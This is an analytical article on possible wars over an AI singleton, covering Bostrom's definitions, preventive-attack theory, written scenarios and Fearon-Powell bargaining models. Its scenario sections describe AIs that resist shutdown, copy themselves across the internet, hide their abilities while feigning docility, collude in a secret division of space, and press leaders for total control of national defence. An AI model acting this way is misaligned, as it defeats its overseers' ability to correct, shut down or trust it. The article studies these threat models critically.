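# War between a state that has an AI singleton and rivals trying to build their own

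## What an AI singleton is and who might fight over one

An AI singleton is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, or a state acting through one, that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world and that no rival can oppose. If a state had such a system but did not yet control every other state, its rivals might attack to stop it, or it might attack them to keep them from building their own. Philosophers, military writers and AI policy researchers have written about this danger, often using the same words in different senses.

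The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Among other things, this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes the singleton in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a global agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. These are problems, like arms races, that everyone would gain from ending but nobody can end alone. The 2005 note also treats this ability as what all singletons have in common, but its definition is more useful for studying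 war because it includes supremacy over rivals.

Neither version requires a machine. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship. Bostrom's other candidates include a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world, and a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that it spreads until rejecting it puts people at a disadvantage. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, and it might enforce only a few background conditions that most people would never notice. A leading state might therefore not need to occupy or govern its rivals, only to make sure that they never build a competing system.

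### A war that the definition seems to rule out

Under Bostrom's strict definition, a war between an AI singleton and its rivals cannot happen, because an agency whose rivals can seriously threaten it lacks the first of his two powers. Even a government of the entire Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A state that has an extraordinary AI but faces a hostile nuclear power across the ocean is much further from qualifying.

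The contradiction goes away if the war happens between the two steps of Bostrom's 2014 argument, as KatjaGrace sets it out. A project first gains an overwhelming advantage, then uses it to form a singleton. Time passes between the steps, and the second may not follow. For example, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It proposed putting atomic technology under a United Nations body, but according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that states aligned with the United States could easily outvote the Soviet Union. The United States did not try to get the same result by force, and its monopoly ended.

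Readers commenting on KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether the US nuclear monopoly was ever large enough to make the country a singleton. One suggested that a few bombs, quickly replenished, could have given the United States control of the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have given up over a few cities. The second argument seems stronger. A state can have an advantage over its rivals without being a singleton, which leaves room for a war between them.

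Military writing uses the word "singleton" more loosely. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, applies it to an AI that takes over central decision-making for an organisation or a society, which could be a single nation's defence establishment. A singleton in this sense can have enemies. Zweibelson also recognises the stricter sense, and calls the period between the system's arrival and its total control a "glide path". During this period, the system is already a singleton within one state but not yet for the world.

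The leader is the state that has an AI singleton. A challenger is a state or other actor that lacks such a system and is trying to build one. The catch-up window is the time between the leader's system starting to work and either a challenger matching it or the leader's control becoming complete. Its length depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. Waiting is risky for both sides, because the leader may lose its position if a challenger catches up, and challengers may have no choices left once the leader's control is complete.

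Most writing on the subject focuses on two states. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, for instance, models the race with the United States and China as the primary actors. Companies build the most advanced AI, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives three reasons why this matters less than it seems. The US government may buy what it wants, and it has already made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also draw closer to the companies over time. Finally, foreign governments may believe in close ties that do not exist, and that belief could matter as much as the facts in determining who gets attacked. Chinese military researchers, for example, repeatedly connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, with the power of the American state.

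### How far ahead is far enough

The advantage in the first of Bostrom's steps is called a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the original definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely. A state might be able to defeat every rival army this year but fail the stricter test because its technology leaked the next year. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give anyone such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level. That would require a set of difficult technical conditions to hold.

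Being much stronger than an opponent does not guarantee victory, as Mateusz argues from recent history. The United States was by every measure more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in Mateusz's judgement it failed in all three. The essay's more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently turned away every attempt at contact. The island is a weak analogy because nobody has much to gain by subduing it, as Mateusz partly concedes. The wars are better evidence, but in them the United States was trying to install or protect a friendly government with losses it could bear. A leader that wanted only to stop other states from building a rival AI would have a narrower job, and might manage it with a much smaller advantage than it would need to run those countries.

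Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every domain. Some writers use a slightly weaker definition of superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, uses the word for systems that substantially surpass humanity "in all strategically relevant activities". Under that definition, an AI that far surpassed people at activities such as planning military campaigns and designing weapons would qualify even if it wrote poetry badly.

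An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself. In Mateusz's account, once AI systems are good enough at AI research to replace people as its main driver, each generation builds a stronger successor, and every gain in ability is multiplied because the developer can run many fast copies of any system that works. A small lead might therefore become decisive. If two projects are on the same path six months apart and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the other. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows how far such a process would run or what conditions it needs. But they show why, as KatjaGrace says following Bostrom, a project that starts just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

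Superintelligence can exist without a singleton. KatjaGrace notes that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties across society controlled them. A state whose companies sold the same system to every government would have a strong AI industry but would not count as the leader.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

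RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes pre-emptive attacks from preventive ones, which people often confuse. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to turn against it and would rather fight now than later. An example is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones. RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum because states make both kinds of attack for defensive reasons.

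Most of the attacks that writers on AI discuss are closer to preventive than pre-emptive. A challenger that bombs the leader's data centres because it fears how powerful the leader will be in two years is acting as Israel did in 1981. Writers on AI do not always keep to this distinction. Mateusz calls a Chinese strike on a United States close to a decisive advantage "pre-emptive", but in RAND's terms it would be preventive unless China also expected an imminent American attack. The distinction could also be hard to draw during a catch-up window. If the leader's system could disarm a rival within hours of becoming ready, the rival would have trouble telling a shift in the balance of power from an imminent attack.

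### Four forms the conflict could take

In the most familiar version, the challengers attack the leader. Patell and Guest argue that a challenger might accept even a risk of nuclear war if it feared "trampling", their word for the leader using its advantage to undermine the challengers' survival as countries. Challengers might strike because they believe in a decisive advantage, even if one turns out to be technically impossible. But they might also wait if they doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get it, or that the leader would turn it against them, or if they expect to catch up eventually.

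An attack of this kind could also stop well short of open war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from covert interference with model training to physical damage. Barnett and Scher expect MAIM to stay stable only while states can both monitor and attack each other's projects, and they don't consider either ability certain to last.

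The state leading in AI might be the one to attack, although the state falling behind is usually expected to strike first. Bostrom observed in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to prevent others from catching up, but warned that creating a singleton by force would be costly and risky while opponents still had significant power. Barnett and Scher describe a US national project that races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide, and they rate its risk of war as high. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. This conclusion is a judgement based on a framework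 of political variables, not a measured frequency.

It is unclear how violent the leader would have to be. A commenter on KatjaGrace's summary argued that a superintelligent system could stop a secret rival project without attacking anybody, by interfering only with its hardware, and that "sabotage" or "containment" would describe this better than "war". That may be right if the rival's government also saw it that way.

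In both of these cases people give the orders, but they might not. Zweibelson imagines one nation's singleton treating another nation's project as a threat and striking it, or two such systems fighting each other, with the humans on either side probably out of the decision. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that many of the things that keep people from exploiting a decisive advantage may not apply to an artificial system. One is caution about large gambles. Most people would refuse an even chance of doubling everything they own or losing it, because the added wealth would be worth less to them than what they already have. An AI that valued each unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the odds were 51 to 49 in its favor. Such an AI could therefore start a war that its own government would avoid despite a fair chance of winning. All of this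 assumes that the AI acts on goals its makers did not choose or cannot correct, and whether that would happen is disputed.

The last possibility is a coalition against any singleton. Unlike challengers who ally against the leader, its members would have to give up their own attempts too. Zweibelson calls this the most far-fetched outcome, because humanity has a poor record of limiting weapons of mass destruction and because AI is digital and gives off no radiation for inspectors to detect. Barnett and Scher prefer it to every alternative they consider. They want states to build the means to monitor dangerous AI development and, if necessary, enforce restrictions on it, leading to an international halt. Their case on detection is stronger for now, because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Barnett and Scher accept that this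 could change. They rate the risk of war under a halt as low, but enforcing one could mean using force against a state that refuses.

A coalition could also form without a treaty. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread, and that in wartime states pool them until at most a handful of factions remain. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and considers this unlikely. This is a strong argument against a small company taking over, but a weaker one against a large state doing so. A country that began with a quarter of world output would need only a threefold jump to equal everyone else combined, provided that the others' output did not grow.

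No AI singleton exists, so all the evidence about a war over one is indirect. It consists of written scenarios, bargaining theory, game models, past decisions about whether to attack a rival's weapons programme, measurements of AI leads, technical assessments of how AI programmes could be attacked and how AI could be used against nuclear forces, war games, and expert estimates.

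## Written scenarios of how the war might start and unfold

### A lead that tempts both sides to strike

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That depends mostly on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. Two projects are very unlikely to go through the rise to superintelligence at the same time if it takes days, but several probably will if it takes decades.

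In the middle case, the leading project could dominate even if its rise overlaps with the next project's. Suppose the rise takes a year and one project starts it six months before the next. Bostrom supposes that the AI needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader then finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the self-improvement point. During those three months, the leader could disable the competing projects and form a singleton.

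Bostrom also gives two reasons why a leader with superintelligence might use its advantage when the United States, with its atomic monopoly, did not. The first is that a first strike might do far less harm. Dialogue Review gives the example of bombing 20 Soviet cities, which would have done enormous human and moral harm and might have lacked public support. A state that could easily disarm every other country without killing anyone would find a first strike far more tempting. The second reason is that people who seize power together, unlike a single AI, must fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, so each of the sixty has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

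Bostrom writes that in a winner-takes-all race, a project that is falling behind might launch a desperate strike instead of waiting for defeat, and that the frontrunner, expecting this, might strike first. An attack limited to the AI project could still set off a larger war, or it could fail because the host country had taken precautions.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on an AI forecast, uses atomic bombs to explain why either side might attack first. If Russia hears that America will have the bomb next year, it can surrender or gamble on destroying the programme. If America has the bomb and knows that Russia will have it next year, it can attack now and win, or give up its advantage and live through a Cold War. Neither side can rely on a bargain that the other would have reason to break once the balance of power had shifted.

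But the real Soviet Union built its own bomb, which is not one of the options Russia has in this analogy. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a scenario in which the trailing country cannot catch up in time. China is ahead, and the United States has already put most of its resources into catching up. Even cutting China's lead to several months would hardly help, because superintelligent systems would think thousands of times faster than human experts. Persuading China to stop also seems impossible. The only remaining option appears to be an ultimatum to halt Chinese AI development, followed by a nuclear strike if China does not quickly comply. This conclusion depends on the belief that a lead of a few months is decisive, since otherwise the United States could keep trying to catch up.

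Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, raises a similar doubt in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the discussion of collaboration in Bostrom's book. He notes that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve, and that they make less sense if building it is slow and incremental. The temptation to strike is also weaker in a slow race, because a challenger loses little by waiting another year.

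A challenger would also have to notice that it was losing. Bostrom thought intelligence agencies might miss the signs, or political leaders might ignore the agencies' warnings. Governments are less likely to miss the signs now than in 2014 because they follow the leading AI companies much more closely, but they could still miss a sudden advance inside a secret project.

### An AI that arms itself

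In these accounts, governments decide whether to fight, but Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that the AI itself would have a reason to prepare for war. They build on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. They add military power to the list, arguing that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth will come into conflict with states, people or other AIs that want something else. To be sure of getting its way, it needs weapons that can defeat them.

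The argument also applies to an AI whose only goal is to help people. It would need to reach everyone on Earth to protect them from other AIs, and some governments would not let it in.

Turchin and Denkenberger count anything as military if it can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. If an AI used microscopic machines to disable a country's nuclear weapons, the country would see this as an act of war even if nobody died. The country might still have other ways to fight.

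The AI's possible enemies include its own makers, nation states, other AI systems and teams that are still building theirs. Turchin and Denkenberger think that stopping the other teams may be more urgent than disarming states, because a rival AI would be harder to fight. The AI might use petty methods, such as wiping hard drives, putting errors into code or phoning researchers late at night to intimidate them. If a team learned that a competitor's AI had started to improve itself, it might rush to launch its own before it was ready, and two systems would then be improving at once.

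How likely this is depends on how close the race is. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times over one year, the second would typically follow the first by about eight hours. They concede that most of the world's AI teams are not trying to build general AI. With ten serious teams, the same method gives an average gap of about a month, which is still short if reaching superintelligence takes a year.

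Turchin and Denkenberger also doubt that the leader would necessarily keep pulling away, as Bostrom expects. If each further gain in intelligence is harder than the last, the follower will close the gap, and several AIs of similar power will exist together. Meanwhile, states are acquiring their own AI and cyber weapons. They conclude that a smaller difference in power could make the conflict more violent, because an AI with only a modest lead would have to fight, while an overwhelmingly superior one might win before anyone could respond.

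The weakest step is the claim that an AI that doesn't aim to dominate the world would have too little effect on events to matter. An AI with the limited goal of defending one country could have an enormous effect, because a government would be acting on its advice. If that government wanted to keep every rival from building an AI, the system would need much the same weapons as one that sought world power for itself.

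Bostrom's own account of an AI acting for itself involves much less fighting. Its makers build a system that can improve its own intelligence, and it becomes better than they are at designing AI. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and pretending to be docile, and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. If the preparation succeeded, the AI would take over with hardly a war, because the catch-up window would close before any challenger knew it had opened.

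### From an arms race to total war

Zweibelson, a retired US Army infantry officer who directed a strategic innovation group at US Space Command, expects rivals to see the danger and respond. In *The Singleton Paradox*, the arms race may begin with one reckless actor, but everyone else eventually joins. In the nuclear race, governments kept control of their bombs and could deter one another, whereas in a singleton race they hand control to the AI, knowingly or not. Zweibelson does not expect safeguards to prevent this, because people cannot contain something far more intelligent than they are.

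In Zweibelson's example, the United States, Israel and China are all close to finishing their own AI systems. The first system completed would probably try to stop the others. It might persuade the other two countries to abandon their projects in return for its protection, or it might strike a rival and start a nuclear war. Zweibelson also asks whether other nuclear powers would keep to the existing nuclear balance once one of them put an AI in charge of its defence. That balance depends partly on everyone involved sharing a human outlook on life, which an AI might not have.

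If the first system fails to stop the second, two national singletons could face each other. Zweibelson imagines a winner-take-all total war between one that works for the good of all humanity and another that protects only its own nation. So one side's good intentions would not be enough to prevent the war, as Turchin and Denkenberger's argument also implies.

People resisting the singleton could make the war much worse. Groups that feared a hostile takeover might use nuclear or biological weapons, or an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics, while they still could. Some might accept a ruined world if that stopped the system. The singleton could also cause this destruction itself, but resistance by frightened people is more believable because it doesn't require a machine with superhuman abilities. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a government could use them because it was wrong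 about what a rival's AI was about to do.

An alliance against all singletons, which Zweibelson calls the most far-fetched outcome, might set up an international body to stop states from building one, or ban the research. Zweibelson writes that this effort could collapse if a state thought a singleton was unavoidable and decided that its only realistic goal was to build one first. If that state suspected a rival of building an AI that would protect only the rival's own people, it might strike first and design its own system for attack.

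The article also considers outcomes other than war. A singleton might settle every dispute and make war pointless, or it might let governments believe they still controlled their weapons when they did not. Zweibelson argues that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do once it became a singleton. If that is right, the accounts of the arms race and of desperate resistance deserve more weight than the account of two singletons fighting, because they depend on human behaviour, which is much better understood.

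### Twelve hours in May 2030

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) combines some of these possibilities into a single story with dates. In late 2026, OpenAI announces that it has an early form of AGI that outperforms the smartest people, and other companies make similar advances. Western governments begin to form agreements to keep the technology from hostile states. One of the agreed rules is that no AGI may harm anyone, whatever their nationality. Some companies sue to prevent a government takeover, but the US Supreme Court allows it.

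In one scenario, China announces its own AGI in 2027, apparently built by stealing from American companies and reverse-engineering their work. That year, the US government uses emergency powers to take control of OpenAI's system and others like it. An "AI Cold War" follows, and wealth and preparations for war both grow quickly. Countries without AGI benefit indirectly but fall further behind.

By 2030, the American systems have produced almost a century's worth of progress in fields such as cancer treatment and spacecraft propulsion, as well as a defence that makes any incoming missile useless. The American AGI then urges the country's leaders to give it access to all defence systems, insisting that nothing else can stop the Chinese AGI from destroying the free world. On 27 May 2030, it takes total control of national defence. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI estimates the threat at almost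 100 per cent and launches a worldwide response.

In one scenario, the two AI systems destroy each other in a battle that nobody sees, and neither side is sure who won. Within hours, almost all advanced technology stops working. There is no way to rebuild it, so humanity is left with the technology of the seventeenth century.

The Chinese response is close to a pre-emptive attack, since the Chinese system treats the danger as almost certain, although nothing in the story confirms that the American system was about to strike. China had an earlier reason to act, because a working American missile defence would leave it unable to threaten nuclear retaliation. Its best chance to attack would have been before the Americans finished building that defence, and Zweibelson does not explain why China waits until the AGI takes command. The story would be very different without the missile defence, and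 whether AI could make one possible is a separate technical question.

The rule against harming people explains why the AIs attack each other and not the population, but it does not prevent the most important harm, which is that most people would starve. Farming in the seventeenth century fed well under a billion people, and more than eight billion are alive today. It is also unclear why a Chinese system would obey a rule that Western governments wrote.

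### A war that stops at a bargain

Forecasters connected with *AI 2027* have written a scenario that begins with a similar rivalry and ends in a deal. It changes two main assumptions of the *AI 2027* story: three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development, rather than one dominating, and the most advanced AI resists when its makers try to shut it down.

Early in 2027, Chinese hackers steal an American model. By September, the leading American company has built Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and has long-term goals that conflict with those of its makers. Agent-4 expects them to discover this, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed, and the stolen copy secretly allies with China's leading AI. The US government shuts Agent-4 down in October, but copies survive elsewhere. In November, Agent-4 spreads itself across the internet and offers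 to help dozens of governments resist American domination. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Iran, start using it.

In one scenario, an Iranian drone swarm hits a data centre in the United Arab Emirates on 4 December. The data centre belongs to the main American AI project, and Iran calls the attack a defensive act to slow the American intelligence explosion. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The project's AI, Elara-3, which serves its makers, advises the United States to make a deal. The United States limits its retaliation to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

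Agent-4 and its Chinese partner had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and much of that depended on turning people against each other. When the United States holds back, they bargain with Elara-3. The Chinese AI will get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter, leaving a quarter for Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. Governments sign a public treaty to control AI, but among them only the highest American officials know about this division. The treaty requires governments to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months. The three AIs together design a new one, Consensus-1, which then enforces both the treaty and the secret deal.

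| | Zweibelson's scenario | The forecasters' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI takes command of American defence | Iran attacks a data centre to slow American AI |
| Speed | About three years of cold war, then collapse within hours | About three months from Agent-4's arrival to the attack, then a treaty by the end of the month |
| Weapons | Invisible attacks between AIs that ruin technology | Cyberattacks and drones, with nuclear and biological weapons held in reserve |
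| Human control | Lost on the American side before the fighting starts | Governments still make decisions, but AIs advise or manipulate them |
| Ending | Both AIs destroyed and civilisation in ruins | A treaty that an AI enforces, with most of space lost to humanity |

The stories end differently largely because Zweibelson's two AIs never negotiate, while the forecasters' AIs contact each other directly and find that they would all rather take a share than fight. Agent-4 and its partner would probably lose a full war, and Elara-3 wants to avoid both mass death and the risk of losing everything. Even so, they need physical limits on computing power until Consensus-1 is ready, because any of them might break the deal if it became strong enough to win alone. If they could not build an enforcer they all trusted, the forecasters' story might end much like Zweibelson's.

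In both scenarios, fear of a rival's AI leads governments to give their own AI more control over weapons. Zweibelson's American AGI uses the Chinese threat to argue for total control, and in the forecasters' story, several desperate governments let Agent-4 choose targets for drones and cruise missiles. The agreement between the two scenarios is only weak evidence for this idea, because Zweibelson relies heavily on Bostrom and the forecasters belong to a research community that Bostrom's book helped to shape.

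Neither story quite describes a war in which one state has a working singleton and its challengers have nothing comparable. In one, the challengers gain powerful AI through theft before the fighting begins. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* comes closer, with a challenger that considers nuclear weapons because it has no AI that could compete. A leading state might therefore face a more desperate enemy if it kept its system secure than if the system leaked.

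### Plausible stories and their probability

A detailed story can make a war seem more likely than it is, even though every added step is another thing that has to happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening as written. The chance of some war over AI could still be higher, since many other sequences could lead to one. The 80 per cent estimate would need evidence from outside the story.

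In the forecasters' scenario, the deal could hold or collapse into a world war, and its main author found it hard to say which was more likely. The story follows the deal largely because that was easier to work out. Bostrom similarly warns that the concrete details of the AI takeover in *Superintelligence* are illustrations of things that nobody can know in advance.

Scenarios are useful for exposing assumptions. Forecasters changed two parts of *AI 2027* to see what might follow from closer competition and an AI that fights back. They kept the year 2027, though it was not their median forecast for superhuman AI, because changing more would have confused the comparison. The result was quite similar to one of the original endings. This surprised the main author, who could not tell whether the similarity reflected something real or a lack of imagination. Role-played crises depend less on one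 author's imagination because different people make the decisions for each side.

The dates are especially uncertain. In 2023, Zweibelson described superintelligent systems as "decades if not centuries away" and suggested at one point that they might take nine decades. By February 2026, Zweibelson expected AGI within a decade or less. The two forecasts are comparable because the later article uses "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Zweibelson still feared a war between national AIs, but the change in date would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to attack, because a challenger that thinks it has ninety years to catch up has little reason to risk a war now.

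## Bargaining theory on why either side might strike first

In the written scenarios, governments go to war because they fear what a rival's AI will do. But a war over AI would badly damage both sides, and they could avoid that damage by agreeing beforehand on whatever the war would have settled. Anyone who expects a war therefore has to explain what would prevent such a deal. Political scientists have studied this question for decades, and their answers help identify which kinds of lead would be dangerous and which promises might reduce the danger.

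### Why a deal should be possible

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. It exists because fighting uses up money the two could have shared, even if one is stronger. If one had a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting would gain that person $70 on average and lose the other $10, so both would prefer an 85–15 split.

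A war needs an explanation beyond the leader's greater strength or the lack of a world government. Fearon considers three reasons states might fail to reach a deal: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

States have private information about their own strength and willingness to fight, and they often gain by misleading others about them. If both people in the example were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. The Japanese knew their army was better than the Russians thought, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. A state with a secret AI would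 have the same difficulty. It could demonstrate a cyberweapon to show challengers that resistance was hopeless, but they would then start repairing the weakness the weapon exploited.

The stakes are indivisible when the sides cannot share what they are fighting over, such as a throne. The position of singleton looks like an extreme case, because by definition there can be only one. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, since states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or even draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war is itself a destructive lottery, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds, but the loser might not accept the result. Two governments could likewise agree to share everything that one AI produces, much as the AIs in the forecasters' scenario divide up outer space, but the government that held the AI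 could later stop sharing.

This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it once the other has grown stronger. Powell thinks scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war and neglected this kind of problem. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, but learning more did not bring peace, because Britain found that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Similarly, inspections and better intelligence could clear up every misunderstanding about an AI programme and still leave a reason for war.

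### Fear of being weak later

Suppose the leader's AI will soon make it much stronger than the challenger. The challenger could attack while it still has a good chance of winning. To prevent this, the leader would promise to treat the challenger well, but both sides know that the leader would have no need to keep the promise after the shift in power.

A challenger might attack even if it believes the leader never would, because the leader could dictate terms to it from then on. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States worried that Iraq would control enough oil to have leverage over the American economy, not that it would invade America.

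Fearon's model gives a condition for when this happens. If everything at stake, now and in the future, adds up to 1, the declining side fights when

q1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, q2 − c)

Here q1 is the declining side's chance of winning a war now, q2 is its chance later, c is the harm a war would do to it, and d is the share of the stakes that comes after the shift in power. The left-hand side is the value of fighting now, and the right-hand side is the best peace the declining side can expect. The rising side can offer it all the present benefits, worth 1 − d. Later, the rising side will leave it only what a war would then be worth to it, since that is enough to prevent one. If that amount is negative, the rising side will leave it nothing.

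A challenger might have an even chance of winning now but only a 5 per cent chance once the leader's system is fully working. If the losses from fighting are 0.2 and the future has a weight of 0.9, attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Peace is worth 0.1, because the challenger gets everything for a short time and then nothing. It therefore attacks, although it is as likely to lose as to win. It would choose peace if the losses from fighting were above 0.4. At 0.45, for example, attacking would be worth only 0.05.

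The same rule applies to a leader that is about to lose its monopoly. If its chance of winning will fall from 90 to 50 per cent, war is worth 0.7 to it and peace 0.37.

| Declining side | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of war | Value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | War |
| Challenger, costlier war | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Peace |
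| Leader | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 | War |

With these numbers, the leader would attack at any cost below 0.8, twice the challenger's limit. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, but it is hardly independent support because it assumes the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A leader facing a nuclear-armed challenger might well put the cost of war above 0.8.

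The rule also leaves out the expense of deterring an armed rival. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". A leader that had lost its monopoly might face a similar expense if it had to stay ahead in AI year after year, which would make an attack more tempting than it appears in the table.

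Fearon's model also simplifies by assuming that the winner gets its way permanently, which makes war look too attractive. An air raid that only delayed the leader's programme by a year would be worth much less than 0.3 to the challenger, unless the challenger could use that year to catch up.

### Why the speed of the change matters

The challenger's decline would be less dangerous if it happened slowly. Suppose that its chance of winning falls from 50 to 5 per cent in nine equal steps, each taking as long as the earlier single drop. At the first step, war is still worth 0.3. But the challenger will have a 45 per cent chance of winning after that step, so the leader will still have to offer it something, and peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. The challenger therefore prefers peace at this and every later step, even though it ends up just as weak as it would after a single drop.

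Powell shows that in a wide range of conflicts, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period is larger than the surplus, which is what remains of the stakes after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a share of the stakes and both sides are very patient. The declining side fights if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the stakes that would survive a war, is larger than the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a sudden fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

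An intelligence explosion could therefore cause war even if the same lead, built up over decades, would not. It would also leave the challenger less time to find allies, strengthen its own forces or negotiate.

A leader could reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European states sometimes did this by letting a rival take territory to offset their own gains. A leader in AI could share chips or access to its models. In the worked example, however, it would have to share so much that the challenger kept about a 42 per cent chance of winning a later war. Few governments would give up that much of a lead unless they thought an attack very likely.

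Sometimes the deal itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A challenger might similarly refuse to close its data centres because it would then be less able to make the leader keep its side of the deal. Powell, drawing on later work by Fearon, finds that this need not lead to war if small concessions cause only small changes in power, but that a concession that changes the balance abruptly is dangerous. If two countries agreed to dismantle AI computing power, it would be safer to do so in many stages, provided that no single stage left one of them suddenly helpless.

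### The advantage of striking first

A state might also attack because whoever strikes first is more likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. This problem can arise between equally strong states whose strength is not changing.

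In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose that a state has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 25 per cent chance if its rival does, an advantage of 0.5. If each side's losses from fighting equal 0.2 of the value of what is in dispute, at least one side will want to attack whatever division they agree on. If the losses are 0.3 each, peace can last.

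Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another sudden shift in power, because a state that holds back gives that advantage to its rival. The mathematics is similar to that of other shifts in power, but the remedies can differ. If both sides fear a first strike, both can gain by making their forces and data centres harder to destroy. This does less for a challenger that fears falling behind. If it sees the leader moving its data centres underground, it may decide that it has to attack before the work is finished.

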